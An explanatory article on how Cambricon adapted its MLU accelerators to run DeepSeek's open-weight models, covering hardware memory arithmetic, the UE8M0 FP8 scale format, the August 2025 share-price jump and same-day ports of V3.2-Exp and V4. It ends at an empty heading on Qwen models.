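# Cambricon's support for DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese large models

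## Cambricon's chips and the first DeepSeek models, to July 2025

Cambricon Technologies is a Beijing company that designs AI chips. Since early 2025 it has worked to run China's leading open-weight models on them, chiefly those of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, and Alibaba's Qwen series. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Developers wrote most open-weight models, including the Chinese ones, for chips from Nvidia, the American market leader. Moving such a model to another maker's chip takes work in several layers of software, and the result can range from a demonstration to a service with millions of users. This work matters to more than Cambricon because US export controls restrict which foreign chips Chinese firms can buy.

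### The company and its chips in early 2025

Two brothers, Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi, founded Cambricon in 2016, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* (2026). The company is "fabless", meaning that it designs and sells chips but pays other firms to manufacture, package and test them. Cambricon's prospectus for a share issue, *2025年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2025), puts 2024 sales of its cloud line (accelerator chips, boards and complete servers for data centers) at 1.166 billion yuan, or 99% of revenue. Cloud sales in the first quarter of 2025 alone were 1.109 billion yuan. The five largest customers accounted for about 95% of revenue in 2024. The company is also on the US Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology.

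Cambricon sells its accelerators under the Chinese name Siyuan and the English abbreviation MLU, so the Siyuan 370 is also the MLU370. Its annual report for 2024, *2024年年度报告* (2025), lists the Siyuan 100, 270, 290 and 370 for data centers and the Siyuan 220 for smaller devices at the network's edge. Neither that list nor the matching passage in the next year's report, *2025年年度报告*, includes the Siyuan 590. The company disclosed that it spent 541 million yuan in 2024, half its research budget, on a "high-end cloud chip" for training large models, but it did not name the product. It also said that it had withheld information whose release might harm its business.

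Information about the 590 comes only from brokers and the press. The Hong Kong broker 第一上海 (2025), or First Shanghai, wrote in February 2025 that large internet companies had tested the chip widely during 2024 and that it had passed in the second half of the year. In a June note, 第一上海 (2025) dated the launch to 2023 and the first regular shipments to 2024. In February, the broker also rated a single 590 above Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and a cluster of 590s at 80% of an A100 cluster. It attributed both figures to "public information" and named no test, so they are better treated as market talk than as measurements. Cambricon's customers were most likely running a mix of 370s and 590s in early 2025, but there is official confirmation only for the 370.

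### From PyTorch down to the network card

Developers write most large language models in PyTorch, an open-source library. A PyTorch program names operations, such as matrix multiplication, without specifying how a chip performs them. On Nvidia hardware, PyTorch runs each operation through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Cambricon has to supply a counterpart for the MLU and keep it compatible with every new PyTorch release. In its annual report for 2024, Cambricon claimed support for PyTorch versions 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5. It also said that three common companion libraries, Transformers, Accelerate and DeepSpeed, now worked with MLUs without modification.

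That is enough for a model to answer one user slowly. To serve many users, an operator needs a serving program, such as the widely used open-source vLLM, which batches requests, manages the memory each conversation uses and splits the model across cards. Cambricon reported that it had fully adapted vLLM to its chips, but it did not release the source code of its version, vLLM-MLU, until September 2025.

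The serving program relies on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a particular kind of chip. Most of a chip's speed depends on them. Nvidia's compiled kernels do not run on an MLU, which has a different instruction set. Cambricon's engineers can call a routine from the company's mathematics library, write a new kernel in BANG C, the company's own language, or start from one written in Triton. Triton is an open-source kernel language whose programs can compile for chips from different makers, which saves a lot of rewriting, though the resulting kernels are usually somewhat slower. Cambricon wrote that it supported every native feature of Triton 3.0 and that the results came close to the performance of hand-written BANG C, but it published no timings with the claim.

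The bottom layer is communication. When a model is too big for one card, the cards must exchange partial results at every step, and when it is too big for one server, that traffic goes through network cards. Cambricon uses RoCE, a method for moving data directly between the memories of different machines over Ethernet, and reported that training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of machines. In *For some Chinese chips, "no end in sight"* (Bao, 2025), an engineer whom Bao calls Jack, speaking of Chinese chips in general, said that links of this kind add long delays between servers, and ranked them as the first obstacle to running the largest DeepSeek models. Both accounts may be right, because training moves data in large blocks and can overlap the transfers with calculation, whereas every delay during text generation makes the user wait longer for the next word.

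In 2024, Cambricon spent about 358 million yuan, a third of its research costs, on its software platforms for training and inference (running a finished model to produce answers). In the prospectus, it planned to spend up to 1.6 billion yuan on software for large models and 2.9 billion on the chips.

### Five things that "support" can mean

Chipmakers use "support" and "adapted" to describe very different achievements in running a model. Five are worth distinguishing because each needs its own evidence.

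1. The model runs. The maker should name the exact version, the number of cards and the number format, and ideally publish code with which outsiders can repeat the result.
2. Its answers match the original's. This takes benchmark scores for the same model on Nvidia chips and on the new ones, especially if engineers have changed the number format on the way.
3. Its speed is competitive. A useful figure gives the delay before the first word, the tokens per second for each user and the total per card, at a stated number of simultaneous users, beside an Nvidia figure from the same conditions. (A token is the word or piece of a word that a model handles in one step.)
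4. It carries production traffic. Here the evidence is a named operator that reports real volumes over weeks or months.
5. Developers can train it on the chip. A completed training run shows this, with the size of the cluster and a check on the quality of the resulting model. Adjusting a finished model on a few cards shows much less.

The steps on this list do not always happen in order. A laboratory may train a small model on chips that no public service uses, or a service may run for months on chips that have never been used for training.

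### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is V3's base model with further training to reason at length before answering, so the two have the same architecture and size, and chipmakers face the same problem in supporting either. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion (about 5.5%) are active for any one token. In most of the model's 61 layers, a small routing module sends each token to 8 of 256 sub-networks, and one further sub-network handles every token. All the parameters have to be held in memory, because the next token may need any of them.

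The other unusual part is the attention memory. As a model generates text, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token and reads them at each new step. With V3's 128 attention heads of 128 numbers each, the standard method would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores a compressed version of 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer. Chipmakers need new kernels for this method, because those for ordinary attention do not fit. The routing also changes from token to token, so engineers cannot know in advance how much work each card will get, which Bao's sources counted as another new difficulty.

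The weights set the minimum amount of hardware. One byte is 8 bits, so:

- at 8 bits, 671 billion × 1 byte = 671 GB
- at 16 bits, 671 billion × 2 bytes = 1,342 GB

Bao's example is a server with eight 96 GB cards, or 768 GB in all. The model fits at 8 bits per weight, leaving 97 GB for the attention memory of all conversations in progress. Stored in 16-bit numbers, that memory takes about 70 kilobytes per token across the 61 layers, so the server can hold at most 1.4 million tokens. Without DeepSeek's compression, the same space would hold about 24,000. At 16 bits per weight, the weights alone exceed the server's memory, so the operator needs at least a second server, which adds the traffic between machines that Jack complained about.

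DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8, a family of 8-bit floating-point formats, and published the weights that way, with a scale factor for each block of them. Nvidia's chips have handled FP8 natively since the H100 of 2022, but Bao reported that Chinese accelerators did not, even those launched in 2024. A chip without native FP8 cannot multiply such weights directly, so engineers have to convert them. They can expand the weights to 16 bits, which loses almost no precision but doubles the memory needed and the data that the chip must read for every token. Or they can convert them to 8-bit integers, which keeps the model at 671 GB but loses some precision near zero, where FP8 values are more closely spaced than integers. The FP8 variant in V3 runs from −448 to 448. An integer grid over that range has steps of about 3.5, so any weight within about 1.8 of zero becomes zero. Few weights in a typical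 block are that small and the damage is usually slight, but engineers have to compare the converted model's answers with the original's to confirm it.

### The rush of February 2025

DeepSeek gained 125 million users in January 2025, more than four fifths of them in the last week of the month, according to 陳 of the Taiwanese financial site Anue. Chipmakers rushed to support its models. The American companies were quickest. AMD had V3 on its MI300X chip by January 25, and Nvidia and Intel announced support for DeepSeek models by the end of the month. Huawei was the first Chinese chipmaker to follow. Over the Lunar New Year holiday, its cloud unit and the start-up SiliconFlow made V3 and R1 available to outside users on Huawei's platform, according to Jiang in *Tech war*. Anue also lists fourteen other Chinese firms, including Moore Threads, Hygon, MetaX, Biren, Enflame and Baidu's chip company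 Kunlunxin. By February 11, 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese portal Phoenix, had counted nearly 20 chip companies supporting DeepSeek. It also reported that Infinigence, a cloud start-up, was preparing V3 and R1 for seven makers' chips at once.

Many of these announcements promised less than they seemed to. Alongside R1, DeepSeek had released "distilled" models, which are small Qwen and Llama models trained further on R1's output. They have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model needs only 14 GB of memory at 16 bits. Any chip that already ran Qwen or Llama could run them, and some firms got them working in hours. Bao noted that some companies specified the distilled models, while others said only "DeepSeek".

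The full model was harder to support. Industry insiders told Zheng (2025), for *Chinese Chipmakers Race to Adapt Chips to DeepSeek Chatbot*, that some makers whose chips had little compatibility with CUDA put teams of over 100 people on V3 for more than a month. Zheng did not name the makers, but Cambricon fits the description because it has its own instruction set and kernel language. A team of 100 would have been about a seventh of its research staff. Yang Jian, the chief technology officer of MetaX, told Zheng that chatbots change every three to four months and that a maker who takes too long to adapt to each one will not earn money.

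Kunlunxin gave more detail than most. In a February 6 statement carried by Laoyaoba, it said that one server with eight of its P800 cards could run the 671-billion-parameter model in 8-bit form, which agrees with the memory calculation, and that 32 servers were enough to train all the parameters. Speeds were generally poor. According to Bao, the leading Chinese makers were running the full model at 10 tokens per second, using 32 cards at 16 bits or 16 cards at 8 bits. They were aiming for 25, roughly a quarter of the speed Bao gives for Nvidia's H100. Comfortable reading requires about 20 tokens per second. Bao does not state how many users those cards served at once, so the figures give some idea of how long users waited but are of little use for estimating cost.

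### What is known about Cambricon

Cambricon is missing from most of this coverage. It is not among the fifteen companies in Anue's roundup, Infinigence's seven partners or the four makers in Zheng's article. Bao names it, with Huawei, Moore Threads and Kunlunxin, as one of four companies that had publicly said they had adapted the full model. The list is incomplete, since Anue reported that Hygon also had V3 and R1 running, but Bao's is the earliest dated report to place the full model on Cambricon's chips. Jeffrey Ding's English translation is dated March 2, 2025, but Bao refers to the end of February as still to come, so Cambricon had probably made its statement by the middle of that month or soon after. No more exact date has been found, nor has any speed figure from these months for V3, R1 or a Qwen model on an MLU. Bao mentions reports that publicly traded Chinese chipmakers had reached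 25 tokens per second, but does not say whether Cambricon or Hygon, both publicly traded, was among them.

In its annual report for 2024, Cambricon wrote that its software supported both training and inference for the "DeepSeek series", the "Qwen series" and Llama, without giving version numbers. Although the report came out in April 2025, the passage describes work done in 2024, so it is weaker evidence of support for V3 and R1 than the publication date suggests. V3 had been public for five days when 2024 ended, and R1 did not yet exist. Read literally, the claim best fits DeepSeek's earlier models. It probably also covers Qwen2.5, the Qwen generation of late 2024, though Cambricon does not say so.

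Two later statements from Cambricon add little. On June 26, 2025 (the year is inferred from the content), the company told investors that its chips "can be adapted" to mainstream open-source models including DeepSeek, according to 格隆匯's *寒武紀(688256.SH):研發的產品是通用型智能芯片*. This wording describes a capability rather than completed work. In September, Cambricon's *寒武纪成功适配DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp模型* (2025) said the company had thoroughly optimized the DeepSeek series and achieved industry-leading use of its chips' computing power, but gave no percentage or date.

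So it is reasonable to accept that V3 and R1 ran on MLUs by the spring of 2025, but the claims of matching answers and competitive speed rest only on Cambricon's word. Cambricon also reported that it had verified the stability and accuracy of training large models on clusters and that customers were satisfied, but it named no model trained this way. Training was a hard market for all of Nvidia's rivals. Yang put Nvidia's share of the world's language-model training at 98% and expected other chipmakers to enter first through the stages after the main training run.

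Cambricon's sales rose sharply at the same time, but they do not show how much production traffic its chips carried for DeepSeek models, because the accounts do not break sales down by what customers run. Yeo and Li (2025), in *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek*, reported a profit of 1.03 billion yuan, against a loss of 533 million a year earlier. But the return to profit began before the DeepSeek boom. Cambricon wrote in its prospectus that it had been profitable for two quarters in a row by the end of March 2025, so the first was the last quarter of 2024, which was almost over when V3 appeared. Enthusiasm for DeepSeek may well have increased later orders, but the buyers could as easily have used those chips for their own models.

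## DeepSeek's August 2025 remark and the UE8M0 number format

DeepSeek released V3.1, an update of V3 with the same structure and size, on August 21, 2025. Chipmakers had until then adapted their products to DeepSeek's models, but DeepSeek now said it had chosen a number format to suit upcoming Chinese chips. Cambricon's share price jumped the next day.

### What DeepSeek said

The announcement appeared on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform. Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* translated one line as "DeepSeek-V3.1 uses UE8M0 FP8 Scale for parameter precision". DeepSeek then commented under its own post, "UE8M0 FP8 is designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips." The comment named no chip or manufacturer, as the Hangzhou government's *China's DeepSeek drops upgraded V3.1 model optimized for Chinese-made chips* (2025) pointed out.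 Jiang added that DeepSeek had not said whether the chips would be for training or inference and did not respond to a request for comment.

DeepSeek gave a different reason in the model card, the documentation that accompanies the weights. It wrote that it had trained V3.1 with UE8M0 scales on both weights and activations (the intermediate values a model computes as it processes text) "to ensure compatibility with microscaling data formats". Microscaling is an industry standard from 2023. DeepSeek did not mention Chinese chips in the card, but both reasons can be true, since a Chinese chipmaker may follow the same standard.

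### 8-bit numbers and their scale factors

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two, with a sign, a fraction and an exponent. E4M3, the FP8 variant that DeepSeek used for V3, has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits. Its largest value is 1.75 × 2^8 = 448 and its smallest positive value is 2^-9, or about 0.002. Three fraction bits allow only eight values from each power of two up to the next, so values between 128 and 256 are 16 apart.

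Most weights are far smaller than 1 and would use that range poorly. Engineers therefore divide a group of values by a scale factor that brings the largest close to 448, store the results in FP8, and multiply by the same factor later. Using one factor for a whole matrix is simplest, but a single unusually large value then pushes many small ones toward zero. Block scaling addresses this by giving each small group its own factor. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 has one factor for every 128 × 128 block of weights and one for every run of 128 activations.

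V3 stores these factors as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can take almost any value, while UE8M0 is much coarser. The name stands for unsigned, eight exponent bits and no mantissa (fraction) bits. Its value is 2^(e−127), where e is a whole number from 0 to 254, so a scale can be 1/2, 1, 2 or 4, but never 3. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalog of number formats, lists the remaining code, 255, as the marker for an invalid scale. UE8M0 is a format for scales, although DeepSeek's wording could be read as describing a new kind of FP8. LongPort's *What is the UE8M0 FP8 that ignites domestic computing power chips?* explains that the values themselves stay in an ordinary FP8 format and only the scales are in UE8M0.

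The format originated outside China. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared hardware designs, issued its microscaling specification in 2023. People from AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm wrote it, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026). *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) explains that the 8-bit floating-point version, MXFP8, has one power-of-two scale for every 32 values. DeepSeek had already used power-of-two scales for certain activations when it trained V3.

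| | V3 | V3.1 | MXFP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | E4M3 | E4M3 (very probably) | E4M3 or E5M2 |
| Weights per scale | 128 × 128 | 128 × 128 (very probably) | 32 |
| Scale format | 32-bit floating point | UE8M0 | UE8M0 |

The V3.1 column is partly inferred. DeepSeek's model card gives V3.1 the same structure as V3, whose documentation specifies E4M3 and blocks of 128 × 128. vLLM's code for DeepSeek V4, a 2026 model, pairs UE8M0 scales with E4M3 values and blocks of the same size. V3.1 came between the two, so it probably uses the same value format and block size.

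If so, V3.1 does not strictly follow MXFP8, because its blocks are too large. But a chip built for MXFP8 can run it after a trivial conversion, in which the software repeats each weight block's scale 512 times, once for every 32 of the block's 16,384 values, without changing the weights. With V3, the software would first have to round each scale to a power of two and then round every weight again to match. DeepSeek probably meant V3.1's simpler conversion when it referred to compatibility.

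### A worked example

Take a block in which the largest value is 0.9. The ideal scale is 0.9 ÷ 448, or about 0.00201. V3's 32-bit format can store that number almost exactly, so 0.9 becomes 448 and comes back as 0.9. UE8M0 offers only 2^-9 (about 0.00195) or 2^-8 (about 0.00391). Rounding up to 2^-8 guarantees that nothing in the block exceeds 448:

- 0.9 ÷ 2^-8 = 230.4
- the nearest E4M3 value is 224, since the next one up is 240
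- 224 × 2^-8 = 0.875, an error of 2.8%

The chip designer benefits in the last step. The chip holds 224 as 1.75 × 2^7, and multiplying by 2^-8 gives 1.75 × 2^-1. Only the exponent changes, so the circuit needs a small integer addition instead of the full multiplication a 32-bit scale would need. In Lemieux and Overton's figures for 7-nanometer chips, an 8-bit integer addition uses 7 femtojoules of energy and a 32-bit floating-point multiplication uses 1,310. The overall saving is far smaller than that ratio because the chip applies scales only once per group of 32 or 128 products.

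Rounding the scale up reduces the range available to the block. Its values now reach only 230 on a scale that extends to 448, and in the worst case rounding up loses a factor of two. This affects the smallest values most, because the lowest nonzero number the block can hold rises from about 3.9 millionths to 7.6 millionths. Values in the middle lose little accuracy, because floating-point steps grow in proportion to the numbers. For example, 0.3 comes back as 0.289 with the ideal scale, an error of 3.6%, and as 0.3125 with 2^-8, an error of 4.2%.

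Rounding the scale down is riskier. The sample procedure that Rouhani and colleagues published rounds down and cuts off values that are then too large to store. In a block with a maximum of 0.99, the scale would be 2^-9 and the largest value would become 507. The chip would store it as 448 and read it back as 0.875, an error of 12%. Rounding up gives 1.0, an error of 1%. *HBQ* (2026), a paper on block formats for inference, warns that rounding down can hurt accuracy and reports that floating-point scales are more accurate than powers of two. The serving program vLLM rounds up when it produces UE8M0 scales.

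How much this matters to a whole model depends on whether developers trained it with the format. Rouhani and colleagues converted the finished 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to MXFP8 without further training. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 75.5% to 70.8%, though its score on easy science questions barely moved. Some of that loss comes from FP8 itself. With 8-bit integers and the same power-of-two scales, the model matched the original within the margin of error on every task, which is encouraging for chips that have integer units but no FP8. V3.1 should lose less than GPT-3 did, since DeepSeek trained it with UE8M0 scales. But the model card doesn't compare V3.1's performance with the two kinds of scale, so there is no direct measurement of the loss.

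### What DeepSeek had asked of chipmakers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The H800 multiplies FP8 numbers in dedicated matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, but those units cannot apply a separate scale to each block of numbers. To work around this, DeepSeek's program moved the partial sum to the chip's general-purpose cores after every 128 products, multiplied it by the scales there and added it to a 32-bit total. Moving data back and forth wasted time.

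So DeepSeek asked for better hardware in the V3 report, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the request in May 2025. It called for future chips with matrix units that accept the scale factors, apply them internally and keep more bits in their running sums. The H800 kept about 14 bits, and when DeepSeek added up 4,096 products in a test, the error reached nearly 2%.

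In the V3 report, DeepSeek also asked for chips that convert activations to FP8 while reading them from memory. On existing chips, the program reads 128 values from memory in 16-bit form, writes them back in 8-bit form and then reads them again for the multiplication.

DeepSeek addressed these requests to the whole industry, and Nvidia met the one about scales early. Zhao and colleagues cited its Blackwell generation as a good example of built-in microscaling. UE8M0 makes microscaling easier to build into a chip, which could help a Chinese designer with less advanced manufacturing. It doesn't make the sums more precise, so a chip could support UE8M0 and still fall short of what DeepSeek wanted for training.

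### Savings and speed-ups

Much of the commentary on V3.1 credited UE8M0 with benefits that come from 8-bit numbers in general. Geopolitechs wrote that it cuts "memory bandwidth overhead by 75%". *How DeepSeek‑V3.1’s New FP8 Precision Supercharges Domestic Chip Performance*, from Architects' Tech Alliance, put the memory saving at 50 to 75%. An 8-bit value takes 50% less space than a 16-bit one and 75% less than a 32-bit one, but V3 already had 8-bit weights, so only the scales shrink, from 32 bits to 8. LongPort identifies this reduction as the source of the 75% figure.

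Storing the scales in UE8M0 saves little memory across the whole model. At one scale per 16,384 weights, 671 billion weights need about 41 million scales, which take up 164 MB in 32-bit form and 41 MB in UE8M0. The change saves 123 MB out of 671 GB, or about 0.02%. For activations, 128 values and their scale shrink from 132 bytes to 129, a saving of about 2%.

Architects' Tech Alliance also wrote that the dynamic range grows to 76 orders of magnitude. That is correct for the scale factors, which run from 2^-127 to 2^127, but the values within any one block still span only about five orders of magnitude, the limit of E4M3.

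A claimed speed-up of 300% also circulated, but no test that names the chip, the model and the baseline has turned up to check it against. The figure is also implausible. Halving the width of the numbers halves the data to move and, on most chips with FP8 units, doubles the rate of multiplication, so a program should run at most about twice as fast as at 16 bits. Measured gains are lower. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) cites earlier studies in which FP8 raised inference throughput by around 30%. Lemieux and Overton cite a Microsoft result in which FP8 training ran 75% faster than training in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and used 39% less memory. All these figures compare FP8 with 16-bit numbers, and none isolates the effect of the scale format.

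Nvidia can also benefit from any advantage UE8M0 offers. Colfax Research, which publishes programming guides for Nvidia chips, describes Blackwell instructions that take UE8M0 scales directly. DeepSeek's model card refers readers to DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's own kernel library, for details of the format, and BestHub's *What Is UE8M0 FP8 and Why It’s Boosting China’s Next‑Gen AI Chips* notes that DeepGEMM targets Nvidia's chips and CUDA. Nvidia offered V3.1 on its own hosting service from August 26, five days after the release (NVIDIA, 2025).

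### The jump in Cambricon's shares

On Friday, August 22, Cambricon's shares rose 20%, their limit for a single day, and reached a record high. Geopolitechs reported that another chip designer, Hygon, also hit its limit. In Hong Kong, the chip manufacturers Hua Hong and SMIC gained 18% and 10%, according to Jiang, as investors hoped the two companies would produce the new chips.

Given its timing, DeepSeek's comment almost certainly helped set off the jump, but the market was already rising fast. Cambricon's shares had more than doubled since a low in July. The STAR 50, a Shanghai index with many chipmakers, gained a record 28% over the whole of August. Bloomberg's *China’s AI Chip Boom Fuels Cambricon, Alibaba Stock Rallies* (2025) attributed the rally to government support and to large firms' growing use of domestic technology.

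The research firm Trivium China wrote in *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025), published the day after the jump, that markets "appear to have misunderstood" the comment. Its headline treats the remark as encouragement to chipmakers rather than news of a finished product. The technical details favor this cautious reading. DeepSeek had adopted the scale format of an international standard and said that Chinese chips would soon use it. It had not said that it trained V3.1 on Chinese chips, that any such chip matched Nvidia's, or that it had an agreement with Cambricon.

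Some coverage named chipmakers that DeepSeek had not. EEFocus, a Chinese electronics site, wrote that DeepSeek had designed V3.1 around the architecture of chips from Huawei, Cambricon and MetaX. Geopolitechs, citing Phoenix News, reported that nearly all the leading Chinese chipmakers were in talks with DeepSeek. The second account is more plausible, but it did not single out Cambricon, and DeepSeek later worked with Huawei.

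### Which Cambricon chips handle FP8

Reports conflict on Cambricon's FP8 support. Geopolitechs describes the Siyuan 590 and the newer 690 as "FP8-enabled" but gives no source. According to Architects' Tech Alliance, Cambricon achieves compatibility through software, whereas Moore Threads' S5000 and Enflame's L600 have FP8 built in. Bao's account of Chinese accelerators in early 2025 implies that neither the 370 nor the 590 has native FP8. The accounts may differ only in wording, because "enabled" can describe a chip that relies on software to convert FP8 weights into a format the chip can multiply.

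The 370 almost certainly has no FP8 hardware, and the 590 probably has none. The 690 is the most likely to have it, but the only evidence is that one unsourced description. It is also unclear from these accounts whether any of the three chips can apply UE8M0 scales inside its matrix units, the feature DeepSeek had asked for. A claim that a chip "supports UE8M0" would not be enough to show this, because software written for V3's scales can also handle V3.1's. UE8M0 scales are powers of two, which are also valid 32-bit numbers, and vLLM has a setting that rounds scales to UE8M0 values but stores them in 32 bits.

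The new scales have one modest benefit for older chips. A chip without FP8 can expand the weights to bfloat16, which has seven fraction bits. Multiplying an E4M3 weight by one of V3's 32-bit scales usually produces more fraction bits than that, so the software has to round the result. The new scales are powers of two, so multiplying by one leaves the weight's three fraction bits unchanged and the expanded weight is exact, though it still takes up twice the memory.

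## Same-day support for new DeepSeek and Qwen models, September 2025 to December 2026

On September 29, 2025, DeepSeek released its experimental model V3.2-Exp, and Cambricon announced the same day that the model ran on MLUs. Chipmakers call this "day-0 support". Tom's Hardware reported in *DeepSeek's new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025) that Huawei and Hygon made similar announcements. Cambricon also published the source code of vLLM-MLU and a guide to running the model, which gave outsiders more to examine than any of its earlier statements about DeepSeek.

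### How V3.2-Exp's attention works

V3.2-Exp has the same 671 billion parameters as V3.1 and differs mainly in its attention, according to vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, a set-up guide for Nvidia chips. Because V3.1's attention reads every earlier token, its work per token grows with the length of the text. V3.2-Exp uses "sparse attention", which vLLM's developers describe as a process with two stages:

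1. A light component, the indexer, compares the new token with every earlier one. Several small attention heads each score the earlier token for relevance, and the indexer adds up their scores, giving each head its own weight.
2. Full attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest totals.

At the model's limit of 163,840 tokens, full attention therefore reads one-eightieth as many entries. In vLLM's 8-bit version, each entry takes 656 bytes per layer. Over 61 layers, the data that full attention reads for each new token falls from about 6.6 GB to 82 MB. The indexer still processes the whole text, but its calculation is much lighter. There is no saving for texts shorter than 2,048 tokens, because full attention reads every entry.

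Kernels for ordinary attention cannot do this. The indexer keeps its own cache, with a different layout from the main one, and the program has to handle a long prompt differently from tokens generated one at a time. Another kernel has to find the 2,048 highest scores, and the attention kernel then has to collect entries scattered across memory. On Nvidia chips, vLLM used CUDA kernels from two DeepSeek libraries, DeepGEMM and FlashMLA. Cambricon had to write its own kernels, though DeepSeek had also published versions that are easier to study and translate, written in the higher-level kernel language TileLang. Tom's Hardware's conclusion that the same model could run on Nvidia and Chinese chips with "only minimal graph changes" may be true of the model's files, but it leaves out the work on kernels.

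### Triton first, then BANG C

To port the model, Cambricon's engineers first wrote its new operations in Triton to get a working version quickly, then wrote fused kernels in BANG C for speed. A fused kernel carries out several operations at once and keeps the intermediate results on the chip.

The indexer illustrates why fusing operations helps. For a 40,000-token prompt processed in a single pass, it fills a 40,000 × 40,000 table with 1.6 billion scores. At 4 bytes each, that is 6.4 GB to write to memory and then read back to find the highest scores. vLLM's developers called this table a challenge for long texts and listed a fused selection kernel among their first improvements. Cambricon did not say which operations it fused.

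Cambricon probably had the model before the public did, since writing and tuning these kernels in a few hours would be difficult. DeepSeek did share the model early with some partners. The vLLM developers, for example, mention testing a previous version of the weights.

On September 30, GitHub user a120092009 (2025), writing on behalf of the vLLM-MLU team, proposed adding Cambricon's chips to vLLM's list of hardware plug-ins. A vLLM maintainer accepted the change the same day. The listing helps developers find the code, but it does not show that anyone at vLLM had tested it. The change affected only documentation, and the user left the fields for a test plan and test results empty.

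### What the 32-card guide implies

In its guide, Cambricon uses four servers with eight MLU cards each and splits the model across all 32 cards. It names neither the chip nor the number format of the weights, but the arithmetic gives some idea of both:

- at 8 bits, 671 GB ÷ 32 = 21 GB of weights per card
- at 16 bits, 1,342 GB ÷ 32 = 42 GB per card

On 16 cards, each would have to hold twice as much, which is 42 GB at 8 bits or 84 GB at 16 bits. With 8-bit weights, Cambricon would need 32 cards only if each had less than about 42 GB of memory. With 16-bit weights, it would need 32 cards even if each had 64 or 80 GB, which are common sizes for data-center chips. The 16-bit explanation is more likely, and it also agrees with the 32 cards that Bao reported for V3 at 16 bits.

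The use of 32 cards is not proof, because Cambricon may have chosen that number for speed or to leave room for longer conversations. The guide starts from DeepSeek's published FP8 weights and has no separate conversion step, so it does not settle the question.

Conversations also take up memory. All of the model's attention heads share one compressed record of the text, so each card normally keeps a full copy when an operator splits the model this way. At 70 kilobytes per token, a conversation at the guide's limit of 40,000 tokens takes 2.8 GB on every card. A 48 GB card already holding 42 GB of weights would have room for at most two such conversations. For comparison, vLLM's developers ran V3.2-Exp on eight Nvidia H200s or sixteen H100s.

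In the guide's examples, Cambricon gave the model three prompts of a few words each, with ten tokens of output, and then one request for 50 tokens. These texts are far shorter than 2,048 tokens, so the indexer had nothing to leave out and the examples did not test the model's main new feature. Cambricon also switched off prefix caching, which reuses work on text that several requests share, and ran the model in "eager" mode, where the program launches kernels one by one instead of replaying a recorded sequence. Both choices make it easier to get a new port working, but they slow down a busy service.

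Cambricon published code, exact commands and the number of cards needed, which together are good evidence that V3.2-Exp runs on MLUs, the first of the five levels of support. An outsider would need 32 cards and a software package, available from Cambricon on request, to repeat the result. The evidence for matching answers is much weaker because the announcement has no benchmark scores. On Nvidia chips, vLLM's guide reports 96% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, although vLLM's developers were also still checking accuracy on release day. Cambricon's claim of "industry-leading" computing efficiency for the new model is not evidence of competitive speed, because the company gave no share of the chip's peak speed, tokens per second or rival's figure.

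### DeepSeek V4

In April 2026, Cambricon announced same-day support for both versions of DeepSeek V4 and again published its code. V4-Flash has 285 billion parameters and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to Machine Heart's *Cambricon Achieves Day‑0 Native Support for DeepSeek‑V4, Uniting Two Chinese AI Leaders*. Other Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, also supported V4 at launch. The research firm TrendForce called this the first time that Chinese chips had collectively provided launch-day support, although three chipmakers had already announced same-day support for V3.2-Exp.

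V4-Pro is more than a larger V3. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists 49 billion active parameters, a context of 1 million tokens, weights in a mixture of FP8 and 4-bit FP4, and two kinds of compressed attention. It also has a new form of connection between layers, abbreviated mHC. Most of the optimizations that Cambricon lists correspond to parts of this design:

- **Compressed attention.** A module called the Compressor merges the records of several tokens into fewer entries. Cambricon sped it up with Torch-MLU-Ops, its library of fused kernels, and wrote BANG C kernels for the attention that reads the entries.
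- **Connections between layers.** The mHC design carries several parallel streams of values from layer to layer, which adds many small operations. Torch-MLU-Ops handles these as well.
- **Experts.** A grouped multiplication kernel, also in BANG C, processes the matrices of many sub-networks together.
- **The indexer.** Cambricon used its chips' built-in features for sorting and memory access to find the most relevant entries faster.
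- **Serving.** The company added five ways of dividing the work among cards and overlapped data transfers with calculation. Operators can also process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another.

Cambricon again used Triton for the quick port. It also introduced CNAgent, an AI agent that writes kernels and ports models to MLUs, but Machine Heart does not report how much of the V4 work the agent did.

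The list matches V4's design closely enough to make it credible that Cambricon's engineers did this work, and the published code supports the claim that both versions run. As with V3.2-Exp, the speed claim has less support. Machine Heart relays a claim of the best token throughput within a latency limit but gives neither figure. It also reports that Cambricon's chips natively handle "mainstream low-precision data formats", but it names neither the chip nor the formats. V4-Pro would need both FP8 and FP4.

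At 16 bits per weight, V4-Pro's weights take 3.2 TB, or 100 GB per card on 32 cards. If Cambricon's cards have 80 GB or less, as the V3.2-Exp guide suggests, Cambricon must have used more than 32 cards or stored the weights in fewer bits.

### Qwen models from Qwen3-Next to Qwen4

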